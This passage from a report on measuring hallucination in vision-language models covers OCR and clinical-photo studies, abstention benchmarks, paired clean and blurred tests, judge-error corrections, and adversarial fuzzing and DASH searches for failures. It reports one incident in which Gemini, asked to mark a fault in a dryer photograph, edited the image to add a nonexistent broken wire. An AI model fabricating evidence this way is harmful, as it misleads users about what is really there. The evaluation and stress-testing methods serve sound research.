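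When the models received text from a conventional OCR program instead of the image, their average scores were still only 66 to 74, so poor vision cannot explain most of the errors. Much of the difficulty must lie in deciding which value belongs in which field, although the OCR text had errors of its own. The prompt also instructed the models to skip doubtful fields, but the scoring counts a skipped field as a miss. KIE-HVQA, by contrast, gives credit for a blank where a character is unreadable.

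### Hand-held photographs of clinical reports

Results from a hospital in India suggest that everyday photographs do not always cause many errors. Staff there photograph printed ultrasound reports with their phones, which introduces blur, shadows and rotation. For *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025), Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues collected 340 of these photographs, transcribed a random 60 by hand, and compared three small vision-language models with five OCR systems.

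| System | Character error rate | Numbers copied exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.1% | 95.0% |
| Phi-4 MM | 3.5% | 94.4% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 4.0% | 92.7% |
| docTR (neural OCR) | 10.8% | 88.4% |
| Tesseract (traditional OCR) | 18.9% | 75.6% |

Tesseract made more errors on blurred and unevenly lit photographs, but the vision-language models' errors had little connection with any of the five flaws the annotators rated. Neveditsin and colleagues conclude that these models are robust to the usual distortions of hand-held photographs.

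With only 60 reports, however, the study could easily miss a modest effect. It also has no clean scans of the same reports, so it cannot show how many errors the photography caused. InternVL3.5-4B got 9.6% of words wrong on these reports and 1.3% on the clean, computer-generated pages of Lee and colleagues. The difference does not isolate the effect of photography, because the reports also contain unfamiliar medical phrasing and the two teams scored words differently.

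A transcription with a low character error rate can still contain important mistakes. The three models omitted or miscopied between one number in 20 and one in 14, and in an ultrasound report a number may be a measurement of the fetus. Some apparent errors were text that the models had transcribed from another document visible in the background. The annotators had left that text out, so these errors were not hallucinations.

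### Clinicians' experience and a reported incident

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) includes a survey of 70 clinicians, of whom 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations. The survey covers text models as well as models that process images. No whole number out of 70 gives 91.8%, so some respondents may have skipped the question.

The survey figure shows how many clinicians have encountered a hallucination, not how often answers contain one. If 1% of answers contained a hallucination, a clinician who had asked 250 questions would have a 92% chance of having received at least one. If the rate were 10%, the chance would reach 92% after 24 questions, so the survey result is compatible with either rate.

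Individual incidents show what can go wrong but not how often. *‘I don't understand how this happens’* (Collins, December 2026) reported that Google's Gemini could not find a fault in a photograph of a broken dryer. When asked to mark the fault with an arrow, Gemini edited the photograph to add a broken wire. The request assumed that a fault was visible, an assumption similar to the false premises in *PVFH-Bench*. This is a borderline case under the definition used here because the invented wire appeared in an image instead of a written answer. An edited photograph may be more misleading than a written answer because it also supplies false evidence for the claim.

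### Observed rates and benchmark rates

GPT-4o did not clearly hallucinate more often in observed use than on benchmarks. In the diary study, 26% of the replies that attempted an answer contained false information. On HQH, the clean benchmark by Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 37% of GPT-4o's responses had a wrong answer or a false claim in the explanation. The comparison is weak because the questions differ and GPT-4o graded its own responses on HQH, while people graded the diary answers.

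Hallucinations appeared in 8.2% of the short descriptions, compared with 30.7% of those that GPT-4o's predecessor, GPT-4V, produced on the AMBER benchmark, but length alone could explain the difference. The app limited descriptions to one sentence. On AMBER, 4.6% of the objects that GPT-4V mentioned were hallucinated. At that rate, a sentence naming two objects would contain a hallucinated one 9% of the time.

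Models seem to abstain less often in use than on benchmarks. In *VisionTrap* (2025), GPT-4o abstained on 69–93% of unanswerable questions when it was given no answer options. In the diary study, it tended to answer confidently even when text was unreadable. However, the images in the two studies have little in common, since one *VisionTrap* category consists of objects fused with animals. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) identifies a further problem with several other abstention benchmarks. They explicitly ask the model to identify unanswerable inputs, which users seldom do.

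The product photographs allow a fairer comparison, because the models, the source of the images and the scoring are the same for flawed and flawless photographs. GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 1.5% on flawless photographs to 25.1% on flawed ones. This is good evidence that a test on flawless photographs would underestimate how often the model errs when blind people use it to identify products, though an unknown share of the rise is due to omissions. The evidence is weaker for sighted users, who can usually see that a photograph is blurred and take another.

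## How to measure hallucination under deployment conditions

The test on blind people's product photographs did not count omissions and hallucinations separately, and its flawed and flawless photographs showed different products. A company that tests its own app can avoid both problems, but only if it plans for them before collecting any answers.

Suppose an app lets people photograph receipts and ask questions about them. Its model might list a coffee that is not on the receipt (an object hallucination), give the total as 54.10 instead of 51.40 (an attribute hallucination), or attach the coffee's price to the sandwich (a relation hallucination). Evaluators can estimate how often these errors occur from a random sample of real requests. They can estimate how much each condition contributes to the errors by comparing the model's answers on clean and altered versions of the same image.

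### Sampling real requests

The sample should include requests that look useless because the photograph cannot answer them, such as a question about the total on a receipt when a thumb covers it. The two-week diary study set such questions aside, which left its overall hallucination rate uncertain.

Two people then record the conditions of each request, including blur, framing, rotation, lighting and legibility. They also note whether the question assumes something false and whether an image arrived. They should do this before seeing the model's answer, because someone who knows the answer is wrong may look harder for a flaw in the photograph. That would make flaws seem more harmful than they are.

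If 5% of 1,000 randomly sampled requests have a condition, its true share of all requests is probably between 4% and 6%. A condition that affects one request in 200 will appear about five times in the sample, too few to measure its hallucination rate. The company can collect extra examples of that condition, as long as it still uses the condition's share from the random sample to calculate the overall rate.

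A team without users yet could use photographs from VizWiz, which were taken by blind people and have naturally occurring flaws such as blur and bad framing. But these flaws may occur at quite different rates in a receipt app's photographs.

### Building clean and altered pairs

Users rarely send a clean version of a bad photograph, but employees can create such pairs by photographing the same receipt twice, first flat and in good light, then the way users do. The second photograph has realistic flaws, but usually several at once. Software can complement these pairs by adding one flaw at a time to clean photographs, at the strengths found in the sample.

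The software should damage the full-size photograph and then send it through the app's actual resizing and compression. A 5-pixel blur in a 3,000-pixel photograph shrinks to about half a pixel when the app reduces the picture to 336 pixels. A 5-pixel blur added after shrinking would be about nine times as wide relative to the receipt and could erase the digits. The clean photograph has to go through the same resizing and compression, or the comparison will mix the effect of blur with that of resizing.

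The resizing also needs a test, because resampling was among the most harmful distortions in *VLM-RobustBench*. The company can compare the model's answers on the clean photograph as the app delivers it with its answers on a copy at the highest resolution the model accepts.

Running the clean images twice is also worthwhile, because models often answer with some randomness. The second run shows how many answers change even when the image stays the same.

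### Setting the correct answers

The receipt's true contents should be recorded from the clean photograph, but which questions the model can still answer depends on the altered one. People who haven't seen the clean photograph should judge the altered one, because anyone who knows that the total is 51.40 will find it easier to "read" in a blur. They should look at the file the model receives, not the larger original.

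| What the altered photograph shows | Correct response | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| A legible total | 51.40 | Any other total |
| An illegible total, but legible prices that add up to it | 51.40 as a sum, or an abstention | Any other total |
| No legible total or prices | An abstention | Any total, even 51.40 |

A lucky guess counts against the model, as in KIE-HVQA. The company can list lucky guesses separately because they do less harm than wrong totals.

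Some questions should be unanswerable even with a clean photograph, such as a question about the tip on a receipt that doesn't list one. Others should be answerable even though the photograph is obviously damaged, so that a model isn't rewarded for abstaining whenever the picture is poor.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* labels each unanswerable example with why the evidence is insufficient. In a receipt, the text could be cut off, covered or too blurred. These labels would help the app's designers, because a user can fix a covered total by moving a thumb but has to retake a blurred photograph.

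### Scoring abstention

The test should ask the model questions the way users do, without hinting that some have no answer. A second run with such a hint can show how much changing the prompt would help.

Each answer then needs a label that separates abstentions from errors. In *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026) score every answer as correct, hallucinated or deflected, their word for abstained. Their benchmark, VLM-DeflectionBench, has 2,775 questions that require outside documents and, in many cases, an image. In one of its four scenarios, the model receives a mix of useful and distracting documents. The table shows what happened in that scenario when the researchers added a strict instruction to abstain unless the documents fully supported the answer. The last column is calculated from the others.

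| Model | Instruction to abstain | Correct | Abstained | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | None | 57.7% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 31% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | Severe | 9.2% | 89.9% | 0.9% | 9% |
| Keye-1.5-8B | None | 58.7% | 4.7% | 36.6% | 38% |
| Keye-1.5-8B | Severe | 36.2% | 42.9% | 20.9% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | None | 37.7% | 52.0% | 10.3% | 21% |
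| Claude Opus 4 | Severe | 32.0% | 62.3% | 5.7% | 15% |

Mistral-Small-3.1 almost stopped hallucinating, but it also stopped answering most questions it could have answered correctly. Keye-1.5-8B's hallucination rate fell by 16 points, yet the answers it still gave were about as unreliable as before. A report should therefore include the hallucination rate among all answers, the rate among attempted answers, and the share of answerable questions on which the model abstained.

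VLM-DeflectionBench's scoring method is useful for receipts, but its reported hallucination rates are not. Moratelli and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, including one copied from a distracting document. They kept only questions that four chosen models had answered wrongly without documents, so those models' hallucination rates of 88–94% in the scenario without documents are largely a result of that selection.

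*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tests abstention with 1,404 pairs of generated videos of physical events, in which a single change makes the outcome impossible to determine. The score requires a model to answer correctly when the outcome can be determined and to abstain when it can't. The best of 16 models scored only 0.292. A receipt test could similarly pair a legible total with an illegible one, so that a model that always answered or always abstained would not score well.

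### Scoring the three types of hallucination

Long answers have more room for mistakes, so a scorer should split each answer into separate claims. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring whole responses with scoring individual claims. Verbose models such as Gemini did badly on the whole-response measure, but on the claim-level measure Gemini did not seem substantially more prone to hallucination than GPT.

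Object, attribute and relation claims each need their own hallucination rate and coverage figure. If a receipt has ten items and the model lists nine, one of them invented, the object hallucination rate is 1/9, or 11%, and object coverage is 8/10, or 80%. The invented item's price should not count as an attribute hallucination, because that would count one mistake twice.

### Running the test without images

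If scores barely fall when images lose detail, the model may be inferring the answers from the text or, as *Seeing without Looking* notes, the image may contain the same information in several places. Removing the image entirely tests the first explanation and gives the visual gain.

A total of 51.40 is hard to guess, but a model can often guess that a receipt includes tax. The company should replace guessable questions or report their results separately. If the model accepts questions without an image, the company should use that as the baseline, since a black image is a weaker one.

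### The average and the worst conditions

An evaluation should report results for the worst conditions alongside the frequency-weighted average, because a model that loses less accuracy on average can lose more in its worst condition. On MMBench, the figures in *VLM-RobustBench* imply that Molmo2-8B lost an average of 2.1 points of accuracy across the 133 settings and InternVL3.5-4B lost 3.5. But Molmo2-8B's largest loss was 33.9 points, compared with 30.5 for InternVL3.5-4B.

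*VLM-RobustBench* also reports a severe-failure rate, the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. For InternVL3.5-4B, this was 13 of the 133 settings, or 9.8%. Thirteen large losses are less likely to be a fluke than a single extreme value.

The company can reduce the effect of chance on the worst result by using half of the images to find the worst condition and the other half to measure its hallucination rate.

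Frequency is not the only possible weight. Zhou, Song and colleagues rate the risk of each item from 1 to 5 and calculate:

risk-weighted rate = Σ (risk × hallucination) ÷ Σ risk

Suppose 10 of 100 questions have a risk weight of 5 and the other 90 have a risk weight of 1. If the model hallucinates on five questions in each group, its plain rate is 10% and its risk-weighted rate is 30/140, or about 21%. Both rates are useful, but only the plain rate estimates how often users receive a hallucination.

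### The uncertainty of a paired result

Suppose the company tests 1,000 pairs of clean and blurred receipts, with one question about each pair.

| | Blurred: no hallucination | Blurred: hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: no hallucination | 830 | 70 |
| Clean: hallucination | 30 | 70 |

The hallucination rate is 10% on the clean images and 14% on the blurred ones. Only the answers that changed affect the difference. With b for the 70 that turned wrong, c for the 30 that turned right, and n for the number of pairs:

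rise = (b − c) ÷ n = 4 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = 0.99 points

95% interval = rise ± 1.96 × standard error = about 2.1 to 5.9 points

If the clean images had shown one set of 1,000 receipts and the blurred images another, the same rates would give an interval of 1.2 to 6.8 points. Pairing therefore narrows the interval without requiring more answers. Narrowing it to one point either side would still take about 3,800 pairs at this rate of change.

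Both b and c are necessary. If the company kept only the 900 pairs without a hallucination on the clean image, it would find 70 new hallucinations and report a rise of 7.8 points, almost twice the true figure. Erol similarly kept only images that the models had answered correctly.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, but five questions about one receipt are not, because a blur that hides one price may hide the rest. If results for the same receipt had a correlation of 0.2, then 1,000 questions about 200 receipts would give an interval of about 1.4 to 6.6 points.

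A cluster bootstrap handles this without a special formula. The researcher draws 200 receipts at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the questions about each one, and recalculates the rise. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the rise varies by chance. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same method in another field, resampling whole scientific papers 10,000 times.

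### Correcting for the judge's errors

Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use a judge model. The judge's sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other answers that it passes. The rate it reports mixes real hallucinations with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

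*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges the same relationship to obtain a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 14% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.85. If its specificity is 0.95, the true hallucination rate is 0.09/0.80, or 11.3%. If its specificity is 0.90, the true rate is 0.04/0.75, or 5.3%. This five-point difference in specificity more than halves the estimate because most answers contain no hallucination, and each of those can trigger a false alarm.

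A judge that gets worse on degraded images can therefore make the hallucination rate appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose the true rate is 10% on both clean and blurred receipts, and the judge's specificity is 0.95 on clean receipts and 0.90 on blurred ones. The measured rates will then be 13.0% and 17.5%. If the company corrects both figures with the error rates from the clean images, the false rise grows from 4.5 to 5.6 percentage points.

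*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example of a judge whose error rates differed between two text models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers.

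The remedy is to have people check some answers under every condition and calculate the judge's error rates separately for each. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 and how much it differs between the groups. This score is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Giving the judge a list of the photograph's true contents instead of the blurred photograph may also help, though it could still misjudge hedged answers.

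Human checks also introduce uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. The table applies the variance formulas behind that interval to the judge with a specificity of 0.95, assuming that the judge scored 1,000 answers and people checked a separate random sample of 300.

| Method | Approximate 95% interval around 11.3% |
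|---|---|
| Corrected judge, treating its error rates as exact | ± 2.7 points |
| Corrected judge, including uncertainty in its error rates | ± 4.3 points |
| The 300 human checks alone | ± 3.6 points |
| Human checks and judge combined (PPI++) | ± 2.7 points |

The corrected judge's estimate is less precise here than an estimate from the 300 human checks alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that, even with unlimited judged answers, this happens whenever the true rate is below about 17% for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. If both are 95%, the threshold is about 6%. Many deployment rates may fall below these levels, so a company with a modest budget might do better to use human checks alone.

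The combined method in the last row, PPI++, starts from the human result and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the 1,000 answers − judge's rate on the 300)

The weight λ is about 0.5 in this example and approaches zero as the judge becomes useless, so a poor judge has little effect on the estimate. But PPI++ requires the 300 answers to be representative of the 1,000. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the two sets have different hallucination rates, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

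When a judge reports no errors, no formula can recover the true hallucination rate from its output. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a deployed system whose judge reported no errors in one batch, and concludes that only independent human labels could then bound the true rate. If people check 300 random answers and find no hallucinations, the true rate is probably below 1%.

### Tests that search for failures

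A random sample can easily miss rare failures, so researchers also search for them deliberately. Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, feeds a program many altered inputs to make it fail. Zhou, Song and colleagues released a version for vision-language models in August 2026. It starts from 2,170 questions about images and alters them by adding irrelevant text, false claims from a supposed authority, distracting backgrounds or extra pictures. A search program tries combinations of these changes on a fifth of the questions and chooses the next combinations based on which ones caused hallucinations. One version of the program uses reinforcement learning.

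The measured hallucination rate rose from 29.8% to 36.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 28.2% to 34.2% for GPT-5.2. The program selects alterations because they cause errors, so these figures do not estimate rates in actual use. The average prompt also became about 17 times longer, and few people write prompts that long to ask about a receipt.

The automatic scoring adds further doubt. Its published agreement with human labels implies a specificity of about 0.67, so it flagged about a third of the answers that people considered free of hallucination. If specificity fell by ten points on the altered questions, that alone would raise the measured hallucination rate by about seven points, as much as the whole increase for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

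Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, search for unaltered images that make a model report an absent object. For each of 380 kinds of object, their program works in five steps:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it.
2. The program uses these descriptions to retrieve 1,000 images from a collection of billions of web images.
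3. It discards any image in which an object detector finds even weak signs of the object, and keeps those for which the model answers "yes" to "Can you see it?"
4. It retrieves images similar to each success, to check that the error was not isolated.
5. It groups the successes into clusters.

A second version replaces the descriptions with generated images, which the program adjusts to minimise:

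loss = −log P(model answers "yes") − log(1 − P(detector finds the object))

The first term rewards images that fool the model, and the second penalizes images that contain the object. The generated images serve only as search queries, so the final results are images from the web.

The searches found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. Some errors are easy to explain, such as seeing a cello near sheet music, but it is harder to explain why LLaVA-NeXT sees a dam in pictures of orange leaves, cartoon frogs or a park bench, and few people would think to test for that. When people checked 3,800 of the images for one model, only 5.2% contained the object, and 7.8% were ambiguous.

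Augustin and colleagues argue that POPE and AMBER underestimate how often models report objects that aren't there. PaliGemma 2, a small Google model, wrongly answered "yes" to 2.7% of POPE's questions about absent objects and 59.1% of those in DASH-B, the Augustin team's own benchmark. But DASH-B contains only images that two other models had already gotten wrong. If one in 100 questions about absent objects involved such an image and the rest were like POPE's, the overall rate would be 3.3%, only slightly above POPE's.

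The number of images found doesn't measure how common such images are among users' photographs. A company can check by looking for similar images in its random sample. If any turn up, they become another condition with its own hallucination rate and share of users' photographs.

### Cost, privacy and ageing

Testing every distortion takes a lot of computation. *VLM-RobustBench* needs 135 runs for each model and dataset, or about 117,000 answers for MMBench alone, even with only a fifth of that dataset's questions. A company that asks 1,000 questions about clean images, then repeats them under six common conditions and once without images, needs 8,000 answers. Checking answers by hand may then take more effort than generating them. If two people each checked 300 answers from the clean images and 300 from each of the six conditions, at two minutes an answer, they would spend 140 hours in total.

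Receipts can reveal names, addresses and parts of card numbers, and images from a medical app would be more sensitive. Blacking out these details protects users but changes the test, because the model may invent what is under the black box. Evaluators can instead record only the conditions of real photographs, then recreate them with invented receipts. This preserves the frequency of blur and bad framing but loses unusual layouts and handwriting. Asking users for permission lets evaluators keep the real images, but people who agree may take different photographs from those who refuse.

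Any fixed sample also becomes outdated as phones, users and models change. Moratelli and colleagues address one cause with a pipeline that can filter out questions newer models can answer without the documents. It kept about 5% of the original questions, but GPT-5 answered 23.7% of those correctly without the documents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 27.0%. The researchers suspect that these models had seen some of the data in training, although wider knowledge could also explain these scores.

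New questions make results harder to compare over time, so Moratelli and colleagues propose fixed, numbered versions of the question set. A company can keep its old sample, draw a new one each year, and run both the old and new models on each sample. If the new model does better on the old sample but the hallucination rate in deployment has still risen, the requests have probably become harder.

### The objection about ranking models

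A test built around one app cannot show which model is best in general. Suppose model A hallucinates on 4% of sharp photographs and 20% of blurred ones, while model B's rates are 6% and 12%. Model A is the better choice if fewer than a fifth of the app's photographs are blurred, and model B is better if more are. Even a shared benchmark has to fix the proportion of blurred photographs to produce a single ranking, and that ranking won't hold for every app.

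If a company publishes its hallucination rate for each condition, other companies can estimate their own overall rates by weighting each rate by the share of their requests that meet that condition. This works only if the rates are similar in both applications. The rate for blurred receipts may not predict the rate for blurred medicine labels, where the print is smaller and the words are less familiar. Shared benchmarks therefore remain useful for shortlisting models, which each company can then test on its own requests.

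### Reporting checklist

A report on hallucination in use should give:

- the app, the model version, the prompt, the dates and the way the company drew its sample
- the share of requests under each condition, and any requests left out
- each alteration and its strength, with the resizing and compression that followed
- who set the correct answers and judged answerability, and how often they agreed
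- the hallucination rate among all answers and among attempted answers, with the shares of correct, missed and abstained answers
- separate rates and coverage for objects, attributes and relations
- the score without images
- the number of answers that turned wrong and the number that turned right in each paired comparison, with a 95% interval
- the worst conditions beside the weighted average
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity under each condition, the number of human checks and the correction used
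- failures found by deliberate search, listed apart from the rates
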